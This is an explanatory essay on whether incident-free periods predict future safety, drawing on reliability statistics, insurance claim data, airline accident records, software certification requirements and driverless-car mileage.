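# Whether incident-free periods predict future safety in technology deployment

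## What an incident-free record is and what people infer from it

An incident-free record is a period of operation in which nobody observed a technology fail in a way that matters. Airlines cite their years without a fatal crash, factories post the number of days since the last injury, and companies testing driverless cars publish the miles their vehicles have covered. People usually infer from such a record that a technology that has run safely for a long time will probably continue to do so. They make this inference about aircraft, reactors, bridges and, more recently, AI systems, and they act on it by using a technology more widely or spending less to guard against hazards that have not yet hurt anyone.

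How far the inference holds depends on details that a phrase like "ten years without an incident" leaves out, such as what counted as an incident.

### The terms

An incident is an unwanted event that causes harm or breaches a safety limit. For a bakery that delivers bread with one van, an incident could be scraping a parked car or the driver working past the legal number of hours. A serious failure is a severe kind of incident whose future absence somebody wants to forecast, which for the bakery is a crash that kills or badly injures a person. A clean record is a period of operation in which nobody observed a serious failure, so the van can have a dozen scrapes and still have a clean record.

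Severity is how much harm one failure does, as distinct from how often failures happen. Minor scrapes, for example, are far more frequent than fatal crashes. Safety requirements usually link severity to likelihood. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) states that the more serious the harm, the less likely it must be.

A near miss is an event that could have become a serious failure but did not. For example, a bakery van that started late speeds through a red light, and a cyclist brakes in time to avoid a collision. A precursor is an event or condition on the causal path to a serious failure, such as worn brake pads or a delivery schedule that rewards speeding. The two ideas overlap. The US National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) describes a near miss as an almost complete progression of events, in which one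 further event would have produced the accident. By that definition, the van's near miss contains several precursors (the late start, the speeding and running the red light) and lacks only the collision.

Organisations draw these lines in different places, and the choice can decide whether a record is clean. The glossary of the ICRP, the international body for radiological protection, defines an *Incident* (2019) as any unintended event whose consequences or potential consequences are not negligible. Under that definition the red light is an incident, so the bakery is not incident-free. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Definitions* lists near misses separately, as unintended events that had the potential to cause harm but did not. Organisations also disagree about what counts as a precursor. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004), the US Nuclear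 Regulatory Commission reserves the word for events above a set level of severity, while other organisations collect anything abnormal. A high threshold risks missing significant events that nobody anticipated, while a low one can make them hard to find among the false alarms. The committee added that a precise definition may be impossible for new or immature technologies, which makes the claim "no incidents" hardest to interpret for them.

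### Exposure and calendar time

Exposure is the amount of operation in which a failure could have occurred. A van locked in a garage for years gains no exposure. For road traffic, the Federal Highway Administration, the US highway agency, measures exposure in vehicle miles travelled and treats it as the denominator needed to interpret crash counts. Exposure can be measured in flights for aviation, machine-hours for a factory, and requests handled for software. The failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure. The Federal Highway Administration's literature review includes one definition of risk, from Hauer in 1982, that divides the expected number of accidents at each level of severity by exposure, so that minor accidents and deaths are counted separately.

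Calendar time is a poor substitute for exposure. A bakery that runs one van for ten years accumulates 120 van-months, and so does a supermarket that runs 120 identical vans for one month. If all the vans are equally busy and neither firm has a serious crash, the two records contain the same exposure, although "ten years without a serious crash" sounds far more reassuring than "one month without a serious crash".

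Engineers routinely pool exposure like this. Slides from a NASA (2023) workshop on electronic parts give the example of three lots of 77 parts, each run for up to 1,000 hours without a failure, which together count as 231,000 device-hours. The laboratory test takes six weeks, but a single part would have to run continuously for 26 years to accumulate as many hours.

The saving in time assumes that van-months are interchangeable, which is true only if every van-month carries the same danger. Schenkelberg (2017), in *Sample Size, Duration, and Mean Time Between Failures*, thinks reliability engineers forget this assumption too often. Adding a second unit to a 1,000-hour test does not show how either unit would behave between hour 1,000 and hour 2,000. Similarly, driving 120 new vans for a month does not show how rust will affect them in their eighth winter.

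### The constant-rate model

The simplest model of failure makes exactly that assumption. Write λ (lambda) for the failure rate and t for the exposure, and cut t into n short slices. In each slice the chance of a failure is about λt/n, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − λt/n) multiplied by itself n times. As the slices get shorter, this product approaches

chance of no failure over exposure t = e^(−λt)

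where e is the constant 2.718. The average exposure before a failure is 1/λ.

Suppose the bakery's van, as the bakery drives it, has a serious crash on average once in 10 years. Then λ is 0.1 per year, λt over five years is 0.5, and the chance of no serious crash in that time is e^(−0.5), or 61%. That chance falls to one half after about seven years and to 37% after ten. The ten-year figure matches NIST's *Exponential*, a page of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, where 63% of units have failed by the average life.

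With a constant rate, past survival has no effect on the chance of future survival, a property that IEEE's *Exponential distribution* and most textbooks call memorylessness. After five clean years, the van's chance of getting through the next five is again 61%. The clean years can change only what a forecaster believes about the rate λ, which nobody knew at the start. The strength of an inference from them therefore depends on the highest rate the record still allows (the upper bound) and on what the forecaster believed beforehand (the prior).

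Real failure rates change over time. Many products follow what engineers call the bathtub curve, in which the failure rate starts high as manufacturing defects show up, falls and stays flat for a long period, then rises as parts wear out. NIST recommends the constant-rate model for the flat period, where most systems spend most of their lives, and notes that a changing rate can be approximated by a series of constant rates, week by week or month by month. Failure rates also depend on a system's surroundings. *Reliability Considerations for the Operation of Large Accelerator User Facilities* (2016) mentions temperature and humidity as reasons why a particle accelerator's failure rate drifts.

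A test that assumes a constant failure rate can pass far more bad equipment than intended if the rate rises with age. *On the Performance of Weibull Life Tests Based on Exponential Life Testing* (Samaniego and Chong, 1999) reports calculations that Zelen and Dannemiller published in 1961 on a standard type of acceptance test. The buyer wants to accept equipment that lasts 1,000 hours on average and reject equipment that lasts 500. The tester runs 28 units, stops at the 14th failure and looks at the total running time. If the failure rate is constant, such a test passes the bad equipment about 10% of the time. If the rate rises with the square of the equipment's age, the test passes it 98.5% of the time, because the tester stops before most of the wear has set in. Even if the rate rises much more gently, the test passes it 46% of the time. A tester who has seen no failures has even less chance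 of noticing that the rate is rising than one who has seen 14.

### Three forecasts

The claim "it has run for ten years without a serious failure, so it is safe" can mean quite different predictions, and people who make it often do not distinguish between them.

The narrowest inference is a same-use forecast. The bakery asks whether the same van, with the same driver on the same streets, will get through next year without a serious crash. Next year's driving will be similar to the driving already on record, and there will be much less of it. If wear is not yet a concern, the constant-rate model applies with little adjustment.

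A scale-up forecast concerns the same system used much more. Suppose the bakery buys 119 more vans of the same model and drives them all in the same way, at the same rate of 0.1 serious crashes per van per year. One van has about a 90% chance of a year without a serious crash. The fleet of 120 would average twelve serious crashes a year, and its chance of a year without one is about six in a million, even though each van is as safe as before. An owner who reasons from "our van has never had a bad crash" to "our fleet will not have one" ignores the 120-fold increase in exposure.

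This problem is acute in commercial aviation because the safety requirement covers the entire lifetime of all aircraft of one type. Rushby and colleagues put that lifetime at perhaps 100 million to a billion flights, whereas a type makes only about a thousand test flights before certification. Even if all the test flights were free of failures, they could not support a forecast that long. Rushby and colleagues argue that certifiers initially need enough confidence only for, say, the first six months with the few aircraft then in service. If those months pass without a failure, they help to support a forecast for the next six months with a larger fleet. Test flights provide only part of the initial evidence. Certifiers also need well-founded confidence, from checking the design and the code, that the software has no dangerous faults at all. Rushby and colleagues offered this account as a theory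 of how certification already works, and proposed experiments to test whether the numbers hold up and whether certifiers recognise the account.

Staged deployment means widening use step by step, with each step justified by the record of the earlier ones. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version for driverless cars in which each stage is based on a conservative forecast over a limited "confidence horizon", and safe operation in one stage tightens the forecast for the next.

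In a changed-system forecast, the record describes an earlier version of the system, such as the bakery's van before it got new software for its automatic brakes. A change in the surroundings raises the same difficulty, for instance when the bakery starts delivering at night. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) treats both as changes of context and criticizes how assessors tend to either carry over the whole record or discard it. It Illustrates partial reuse with a driverless car that moves from winter to summer conditions in the same city. Although the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 failure-free winter driving scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. The inputs are illustrative and others would give a different ratio, but this is a large reduction for a change that the assessor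 expects to be harmless.

Many changes are harder to notice than a change of season. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, lists firmware updates, recalibrated sensors, new tools and new users among the things that can invalidate a safety claim without any obvious failure. Scaling up tends to cause several of these changes. For example, a bakery with 120 vans has to hire drivers who do not know the streets.

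### Three views of the inference

Some people hold that a clean record is good evidence of future safety. They reason that a dangerous system in heavy use should have failed by now, and that a high failure rate becomes less plausible the longer the system runs without an incident. Engineering standards give this view some official support. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point to UL 4600, for autonomous products, and IEC 61508, for safety-related electronics, both of which encourage the use of operating experience in a safety argument.

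Others hold that an incident-free record is weak evidence about rare disasters, even if it is informative about common mishaps. The failures that matter most may be so infrequent that a long period without incidents would be expected whether or not the system is acceptably safe. The record may also be clean for reasons unrelated to safety. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists limited use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting and luck.

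The most pessimistic view is that long success can itself erode safety, because people who never see an accident stop expecting one, and then trim the margins and skip the checks that had prevented accidents. The National Academy of Engineering's committee recommended circulating news of precursors in organisations where accidents are rare, to reduce complacency. People who trust a clean record and people who doubt its bearing on rare disasters can both accept that the accident rate λ is fixed, and disagree only about how much the record reveals about it. If success makes people careless, λ rises during the quiet years, and forecasters become more confident while the system becomes more dangerous.

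## The case that a clean record predicts future safety

Motor insurers charge drivers less for each year they go without a claim. Insurance data support this discount, showing that claim-free drivers go on to have fewer claims than other drivers. People who trust clean records think the same reasoning applies to technologies. They add that using a technology reveals faults, which engineers then fix, and they point to airlines and railways whose good records have lasted for half a century or more.

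### Sorting safe drivers from dangerous ones

Insurers can learn from a clean record because they do not know a driver's claim rate λ, which varies between drivers. Dangerous drivers tend to have a claim sooner, so safe drivers make up a growing share of those who remain claim-free.

In *An Actuarial Note on the Credibility of Experience of a Single Private Passenger Car*, the actuaries Bailey and Simon illustrate this with 250,000 imaginary drivers of three kinds.

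| Claims per year | Drivers at the start | Still claim-free after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100,000 | 86,071 |
| 0.10 | 100,000 | 74,082 |
| 0.20 | 50,000 | 27,441 |

The most dangerous drivers make up 20% of the original group but only 15% of those still claim-free after three years. The average rate among the claim-free drivers is therefore 0.092 claims a year, compared with 0.100 for the original group, although no individual has become safer.

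The gamma-Poisson model, which insurers use for the same purpose, replaces the three kinds of driver with a continuous range. The Poisson part is the constant-rate model, with a separate λ for each driver. The gamma part is a curve that shows how common each value of λ is. Its height is proportional to λ^(a−1)e^(−bλ), where a and b set the curve's shape, and the average rate across all drivers is a/b.

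A driver with rate λ has a chance of e^(−λt) of going t years without a claim. To find out who is left after t clean years, the insurer multiplies the curve by that chance:

λ^(a−1)e^(−bλ) × e^(−λt) = λ^(a−1)e^(−(b+t)λ)

The result is another gamma curve, with b + t in place of b, so

expected claims per year after t claim-free years = a/(b + t)

With a = 1 and b = 10, a new driver's expected rate is 0.10 claims a year. Ten clean years halve it to 0.05, and another twenty clean years halve it again. A claim adds 1 to a, so a driver with one claim in ten years has an expected rate of 2/20, or 0.10, the same as a new driver's.

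*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) applies the same mathematics to a single computer program. Here the gamma curve describes a forecaster's prior for the program's failure rate, rather than how rates vary across a population. After t years without a failure, the chance of a further s years without one is ((b + t)/(b + t + s))^a. With a = 1 and b = 10 again, the chance that the next ten years will be free of failures is 50% at the start and 67% after ten clean years.

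### What the claims data show

Many European and Asian insurers use "bonus-malus" systems, which lower a driver's premium after a clean year and raise it after a claim. Lemaire (1998), in *Bonus-Malus Systems*, describes a Belgian scale of 23 premium classes, on which a driver drops one class for a clean year and climbs four for the first claim in a year. The average driver there has a claim about once in ten years, so most drivers end up in the cheapest classes. To keep the average premium steady, insurers would have to move a driver up eight or nine classes for each claim, a penalty that Lemaire considers statistically justified but commercially impossible. He reports that a driver's past claims are a better predictor of future claims than age, type of car or place of residence.

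Bailey and Simon used claims from nearly every insurer in Canada for 1957 and 1958. Their largest class was cars driven for pleasure, with no male driver under 25.

| Years since the last accident, or since getting a licence | Claim frequency relative to the class average |
|---|---|
| None | 1.476 |
| One | 1.322 |
| Two | 1.176 |
| Three or more | 0.920 |

Drivers with no clean years had 60% more claims than drivers with three or more. Inexperience explains some of the gap, because the first group includes newly licensed drivers. The pattern is also evidence against crashes mostly teaching people to be careful, since drivers would then have fewer claims after making one. The textbook chapter *Bonus-Malus* likewise reports that one claim makes further claims significantly more likely.

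The effect in Canada was smaller than the worked example suggests. With a = 1 and b = 10, three clean years should cut the expected rate by 23%, but Canadian drivers with at least three clean years had an accident rate only 8% below average. Older years also counted for less than expected. Among the imaginary drivers, three clean years lower the average rate 2.8 times as much as one year does, but in the Canadian data the ratio was 1.7. Bailey and Simon attribute part of the shortfall to drivers joining and leaving the class. The rest, they argue, means either that a driver's chance of an accident changes over time or that risk is unevenly spread, with some people far more accident-prone than others. If people's driving changes, a clean year from long ago is weaker evidence of how they drive now.

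Sorting drivers by their records also depends on how much their risks differ. The Canadian insurers' other classes, such as unmarried car owners under 25, were narrower, and a clean record was less informative in them relative to how often their members had claims. Bailey and Simon concluded that merit rating would add little accuracy to a system that already classified drivers finely.

A clean record partly reflects low exposure. Bailey and Simon (1960), in *Two Studies in Automobile Insurance Ratemaking*, found that claims history separated good risks from bad almost as well as the insurers' classes did. Both methods left a lot of variation unexplained, and the evidence suggested that annual mileage was an important cause of it. *The Use of Annual Mileage as a Rating Variable* (2015) uses data from Taiwan and recommends basing prices mainly on mileage and bonus-malus class together. Someone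 who drives only on Sundays can stay claim-free for years, but an insurer who relied on that record would underestimate the risk once that person started commuting.

### Finding and fixing faults

Sorting drivers doesn't make any of them safer, but a technology can become safer with use if its failures lead engineers to faults that they then remove. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, testers of a command-and-control system fixed faults as failures revealed them, and a statistical model estimated the program's average running time before the next failure.

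| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

The program became nearly four times as reliable between the 40th failure and the 130th, but total test time had to grow almost twelvefold. Although this result comes from one program and one statistical model, Littlewood and Strigini report that they have consistently seen the same diminishing returns in their own work.

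Their explanation is that some faults cause failures much more often than others. A fault that causes a failure every day will probably show itself in the first week, and removing it improves reliability a lot. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing each one improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

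A repair can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could be than the original. Most models of this kind assume that every repair works or that occasional setbacks average out. The only way to gain confidence in a repair seems to be running the software for a long time afterwards without the repair causing a failure. Even then, the forecast holds only for use that resembles the testing.

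Unlike the sorting argument, the fault-removal argument depends on failures happening. The command-and-control program improved because it failed 130 times. If a system has had no failures of any kind, its engineers have had nothing to fix, and the argument gives no reason to think it has improved. The argument is most useful for a system with many minor incidents and no serious failure, provided the minor incidents come from the same faults that could cause a serious failure.

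Machines without complex software can improve in a similar way from one generation to the next. Designers replace the part that fails most often with one that does better in tests, and leave the rest alone. Littlewood and Strigini accept that people can often build trust in conventional products through such a history. They are much more doubtful about software, because nobody has a convincing measure of how similar a new program is to an old one.

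### Records that lasted

Commercial aviation has perhaps the best long-run safety record of any dangerous technology. Arnold Barnett, a management scientist at MIT, measures it by a passenger's chance of being killed on a flight. *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, from MIT News, reports his worldwide figures, which he and Jan Reig Torra extended to 2022.

| Period | Passenger deaths per boarding |
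|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk has fallen by about 7% a year, halving every decade. At the end of each of these periods, it would have been correct to predict that the next would be at least as safe. The series includes accidents and deliberate attacks but excludes deaths from Covid-19 caught on board.

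More recent figures come from other organisations and do not directly extend the series. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025. Eight were fatal and killed 394 people on board, compared with seven fatal accidents and 244 deaths in 2024. ITTN's *IATA Figures Show 2025 was a Very Safe Year for Air Transport* gives IATA's fatality risk per million flights as 0.17 for 2025, 0.06 for 2024 and 0.12 on average over five years. By contrast, the consultancy To70, whose review covers only passenger flights, found a lower fatal accident rate in 2025 than in 2024. Calder's *How safe was air travel in 2025?* gives To70's figures as one fatal accident per seven million flights in 2025 and about one per five million in 2024.

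Such comparisons depend on a handful of crashes, so one year is weak evidence of the trend. The rate of all accidents, fatal or not, is steadier because there are more of them, and it has barely improved lately. IATA's *Safety Report* (2026) gives an average of 1.31 accidents per million flights over the past ten years and 1.27 over the past five.

Japan's Shinkansen, the high-speed railway that opened in 1964, is another common example. In its first sixty years, no passenger died in a derailment or collision. An earthquake derailed a train in 2004 without killing anyone, so the railway's record is clean only if we count passenger deaths in crashes rather than all incidents.

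Good records sometimes end abruptly. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell system's telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

### Whether past safety predicted later safety

The lists of disasters after long periods of success that critics of the inference often cite are a misleading test, because their compilers start with the failures. Suppose that 1,000 factories each have ten clean years, and that five of them have a serious failure in the eleventh. Someone writing about only those five could truthfully report that every failure followed ten clean years. But someone who had predicted a clean eleventh year for all 1,000 factories would have been right 995 times. Lists of long successes have the opposite bias, because they leave out companies that crashed and closed.

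A fairer test compares the earlier and later records of every operator, including those that never had a serious failure. Airlines suit this test well because regulators count flights as well as crashes.

For the US airline industry as a whole, past accident rates have been a good guide to later ones. In *Fear of Flying?*, Rose (1991) compared the trend in accident rates at large US airlines from 1955 to 1977 with the rates after 1978, when the government stopped controlling fares and routes. Accident rates stayed close to what the old trend predicted, though slightly above it from 1987 to 1990, even though many people had feared that competition would make flying more dangerous. Because the trend was downward, it correctly predicted that airlines would keep getting safer, not just that they would stay as safe as they were.

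Large groups of airlines have also tended to keep the same safety ranking. *Airline Safety: Some Empirical Findings* examined 58 major airlines and rated the safety of the US domestic carriers as excellent. Barnett and Higgins, in *Airline Safety: The Last Decade* (1989), found that the largest of those carriers were still the safest group in the world in 1977–86. *Aviation Safety: A Whole New World?* found that in 2008–17 countries continued to fall into three groups with very different levels of risk. The exceptions included China, whose safety performance had become extremely strong, and the EU's eastern members, which had no fatalities in that decade.

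The records of individual airlines have predicted much less. *Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index*, a review of research on US carriers, uses Barnett's data to rank eight major airlines by passenger death risk over three periods. The first and last periods do not overlap, so we can test whether an airline's earlier rank predicted its later one.

| Airline | Rank in 1974–83 | Rank in 1984–93 |
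|---|---|---|
| C | 1 (no deaths) | 5 |
| D | 2 (no deaths) | 7 |
| H | 3 (no deaths) | 8 |
| E | 4 (no deaths) | 2 (no deaths) |
| B | 5 | 4 |
| G | 6 | 6 |
| A | 7 | 1 (no deaths) |
| F | 8 | 3 |

Four airlines had a clean record in the first decade. Three of them had deaths in the second decade and ranked fifth, seventh and last. The airline that had ranked second to last in the first decade had none in the second. A passenger who chose an airline by its record would have done no better than one who chose at random, and possibly worse.

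The passenger could still reasonably expect a safe flight. The risk on US domestic jets was about one death per seven million flights in both 1977–86 and 1987–96. Fatal crashes were so rare that airlines with the same underlying risk could have different records over ten years. As with the narrow classes of Canadian drivers, there was little difference in risk for the records to reveal.

A Flight Safety Foundation (1988) article took the opposite view, citing a Boeing study of 347 operators over ten years. About 16% of the operators had above-average rates of crew-caused accidents, and they accounted for more than 80% of all accidents. However, the study measured the rates and the accidents over the same period. When accidents are rare, most operators have none and any operator that has one is likely to have an above-average rate, so some concentration would appear even if all the operators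 were equally safe.

A single airline's clean record can be misleading, especially when the airline is new. Rose reports that Barnett and Higgins compared established US carriers with 19 airlines that began flying jets after 1978. Between 1979 and 1986, the risk of death was more than 13 times as high on the new airlines, at one in 870,000 flights compared with one in 11.8 million on the established carriers. Yet 16 of the 19 new airlines had no passenger deaths, because each had flown so little that a clean record was likely even at the higher risk. Knowing that an airline was new would have told a passenger more than its clean record did. The comparison rests on three fatal accidents, so the true gap could be considerably smaller or larger.

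An airline's record also depends on where it flies. In the slides *World Airline Safety*, Barnett (2015) put the risk per boarding in 2008–14 at one in 25 million for rich countries and one in a million for the least developed. But rich countries' airlines had no advantage when the airlines flew similar routes. On flights between cities in rich countries and cities elsewhere, Barnett found that the risk from 2000 to 2015 was one in 2 million on rich countries' airlines and one in 2.5 million on the others.

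### Whether good records need upkeep

The people closest to the aviation industry attribute its safety record to sustained effort, so the record does not suggest that a technology with a long clean history can more or less be left alone. Barnett's work with Reig Torra measures results rather than causes, but he suggests that the improvement came from extensive training, technology such as collision-avoidance systems, and the work of bodies such as the US aviation regulator and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. AviationPros' *How Safe Is Air Travel, Really?* quotes Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of that board, as saying "we've got to keep the pressure on". To70's reviewer argues that the industry has to learn more from precursors now that it has so few accidents to study.

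The 2025 accident rates are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Airlines on the register of IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights, while other airlines had 2.55. The audits may improve safety, but well-run airlines may also be more likely to seek them.

Financial data offer some further evidence, because safety work costs money. In an earlier study of 35 US airlines, Rose found that higher profits were associated with fewer accidents the following year. When an airline's operating margin rose from 5% to 10%, its total accident rate tended to be about 5% lower and its fatal accident rate more than 15% lower. The link seemed strongest for small and medium-sized airlines and may not hold for the largest. The study suggests that an airline with a good record can still become more dangerous when money is short.

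Cutting maintenance does not always do harm, though. Rose also describes Kennet's study of 42 jet engines at seven airlines. After deregulation, the airlines waited longer between shop visits, but the engines were no more likely to shut down.

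## The case that a clean record says little about rare disasters

Most of the new US airlines that Barnett and Higgins studied had no passenger deaths, but they had flown so little that a dangerous airline would probably have had a clean record too. People who doubt that clean records predict safety think most forecasts about rare disasters share this weakness. If an acceptable system would have a disaster once in a million years, a system a thousand times worse would have a 90% chance of getting through a century without one.

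People who make this case accept that a clean record is evidence of safety, but they dispute how much evidence it provides. A little algebra settles much of that dispute.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has a chance p of a serious failure each time someone uses it. The chance of n uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would have produced so clean a record less than 5% of the time. The highest value they cannot reject is the upper bound at 95% confidence, and it solves

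(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the chance of failure per use is about 3% after 100 clean uses and about 0.3% after 1,000. For a system that runs continuously, solving e^(−λt) = 0.05 gives a similar bound on the failure rate, λ ≈ 3/t, where t is the time without a failure. The bakery van's ten clean years are therefore consistent with a rate as high as 0.3 serious crashes a year. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

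Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought the rule of three to doctors' attention in 1983, in an article called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, revisit an example from that article. Radiologists inject patients with a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has such a reaction. The rule puts the upper bound on the new agent's risk at 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the old agent's risk. If the two agents were equally risky, there would still be a 78% chance that none of the 167 patients would react. Doctors would need about 2,000 patients without a reaction to bring the upper bound down to the old agent's 0.15%. By the same rule, the Space Shuttle's 24 successful flights before the Challenger disaster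 could not rule out a failure rate of one flight in eight.

A clean record does little to distinguish between failure rates below the upper bound. After a million clean hours, the bound is three failures per million hours. A system with a tenth of that rate would have had a 74% chance of running that long without a failure, one with a hundredth a 97% chance, and one with a thousandth a 99.7% chance. All three would probably have clean records, although their failure rates differ by up to a hundredfold.

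### From an upper bound to a forecast

A 95% upper bound on the failure rate means only that higher rates would seldom have produced the record. People often misread it as a 95% chance that the rate is lower. A forecaster also needs a prior to say how probable a rate is, or how likely the system is to keep running. Littlewood and Strigini prefer using a prior because it gives a single probability for the next failure, which is the event people care about.

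They ask what a forecaster should conclude who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for time t0 without failing. To represent ignorance, they treat every failure rate λ as equally likely beforehand. That makes the gamma curve flat, with a = 1 and b = 0, and their survival formula reduces to

chance of surviving a further t = ((0 + t0)/(0 + t0 + t))^1 = t0/(t0 + t)

After a million clean hours, the program has a 50% chance of running cleanly for another million and a 10% chance of running cleanly for another 9 million. The longest further period it has a 95% chance of completing cleanly is about 53,000 hours, one nineteenth of the length of its record. A 50% chance of another billion clean hours requires a record of a billion clean hours.

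The argument is weakest in its claim that the prior expresses ignorance. Treating every failure rate as equally likely implies that five to six failures an hour is as plausible as zero to one, which nobody believes about software that has reached final testing. Littlewood and Strigini concede that this prior is rather unrealistic. Their first idea, letting the gamma curve's parameters a and b both shrink towards zero, does not work when there have been no failures, because the resulting weights do not add up to a finite total.

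Another standard prior, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, weights each rate λ in proportion to 1/√λ, which favours low rates. The chance of surviving a further time t is then the square root of t0/(t0 + t). The same million clean hours give a 71% chance of surviving another million and a 32% chance of surviving another 9 million. Both priors are meant to add no information, but the Jeffreys forecast for the 9 million hours is about three times the other.

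Such differences would have little effect on the result if there were many failures to count, but Winkler and colleagues show that they matter when there are none. For the 167 patients, a family of priors that statisticians regard as neutral gives 95% bounds from almost zero to 1.8%. With ten patients, the range extends to 24%. Winkler and colleagues conclude that nobody can call such an analysis objective.

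### Believing that a system may never fail

All the priors so far rule out a failure rate of exactly zero. That makes sense for a brake pad, which will eventually wear out. But software fails because of mistakes in its design, so a program without any will never fail, however long it runs.

Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to two possibilities: the program never fails, or it fails on average once per million hours. A perfect program is certain to get through a million hours, while the imperfect one has a chance of e^(−1), or 37%. After a clean million hours,

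chance that the program never fails = 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.37) = 73%

This belief changes long forecasts most, because a program that never fails is as safe over 9 million hours as over one.

| Belief before the record | Chance of another 100,000 clean hours | Another 1 million | Another 9 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rate equally likely | 91% | 50% | 10% |
| Jeffreys prior | 95% | 71% | 32% |
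| Even odds of "never fails" and "once per million hours" | 97% | 83% | 73% |

Most of the 73% comes from the forecaster's initial 50% belief that the program was perfect. A forecaster who started at 1% would end below 3% after the same record. The result also depends on how often an imperfect program would fail. If it fails once per 100 million hours, it is almost as likely as a perfect one to run for a million hours without failure, so a clean record of that length raises the chance of perfection only from 50% to 50.2%.

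The argument therefore needs independent grounds for thinking the program may be perfect. For aircraft, Rushby and colleagues look to checks on the design and code. Littlewood and Strigini were more doubtful in 1993, because a mathematical proof that a program is correct can contain errors, and it applies to a formal description that may not match the real program and its surroundings. They thought proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but knew of no problem for which that was yet true.

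### Records compared with requirements

The most frequently quoted safety requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation, or 10^-9 per hour. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

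By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most one per billion hours takes 3 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to reach that total. A perfect record over the fleet's 30-year life would support a limit of only one failure per 30 million hours, about 33 times the required rate. The requirement is reasonable, but the fleet would retire long before its record could show that the aircraft met it.

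The IEC 61508 standard has a "proven in use" route, which lets a manufacturer argue from operating history that an existing component is safe enough. The manufacturer must show that earlier use resembled the intended use and that someone would have recorded any failures. For equipment that operates continuously, the standard's least demanding level permits a failure rate of 10^-5 per hour. Supporting that rate at 99% confidence takes about 460,000 hours without a failure, which is more than 50 years for one unit or about six months for 100 units. Each tenfold reduction in the permitted rate requires ten times as many hours.

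| Highest acceptable failure rate per hour | Clean hours for 95% confidence | Clean hours for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-5 (IEC 61508, least demanding level) | 300,000 | 460,000 |
| 10^-8 (IEC 61508, most demanding level) | 300 million | 460 million |
| 10^-9 (airliners) | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |
| 10^-12 (a processor for urban trains) | 3 trillion | 4.6 trillion |

The airliner figure leaves out software faults. The industry's certification guidance set no numerical target for them because its drafters found no method that could justify enough confidence in one. The drafters asked instead for good development practice, which Littlewood and Strigini think provides far less assurance than the risk requires.

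British nuclear guidelines instead barred plant designers from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. Testing to that limit is feasible, since about 30,000 demands without a failure would support it at 95% confidence. Separate protection systems have to provide the rest of the plant's safety. The drawback is that designers must keep those systems even if the software is far more reliable than anyone can show.

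### Driverless cars

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. The United States had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so they calculated that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety through test driving alone before putting the cars into service.

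Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has now driven about that far. It counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. The total was just over 220 million at the end of March (Waymo, 2026), so the fleet probably passed 275 million in early July. It drove most of those miles as a commercial service, so the public was exposed to the risk while the evidence accumulated.

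The record does include deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026), an article on the Arizona news site tucson.com, found one death in the crash reports that Waymo sent to the US road safety regulator between June 2025 and May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell into the road, where an oncoming car hit the rider and drove off. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports another death in Dallas in August 2026, after the mileage count ends, in which a car struck a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane.

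Neither account suggests that the Waymo caused the death. But the human figure of 1.09 includes every road death, whoever was at fault, so a fair comparison has to count such deaths too. If m is the number of deaths expected at the human rate, the chance of seeing at most one is e^(−m)(1 + m), which falls to 5% when m is 4.74. With one death, the required distance therefore rises to 435 million miles, and with two, it rises to about 580 million.

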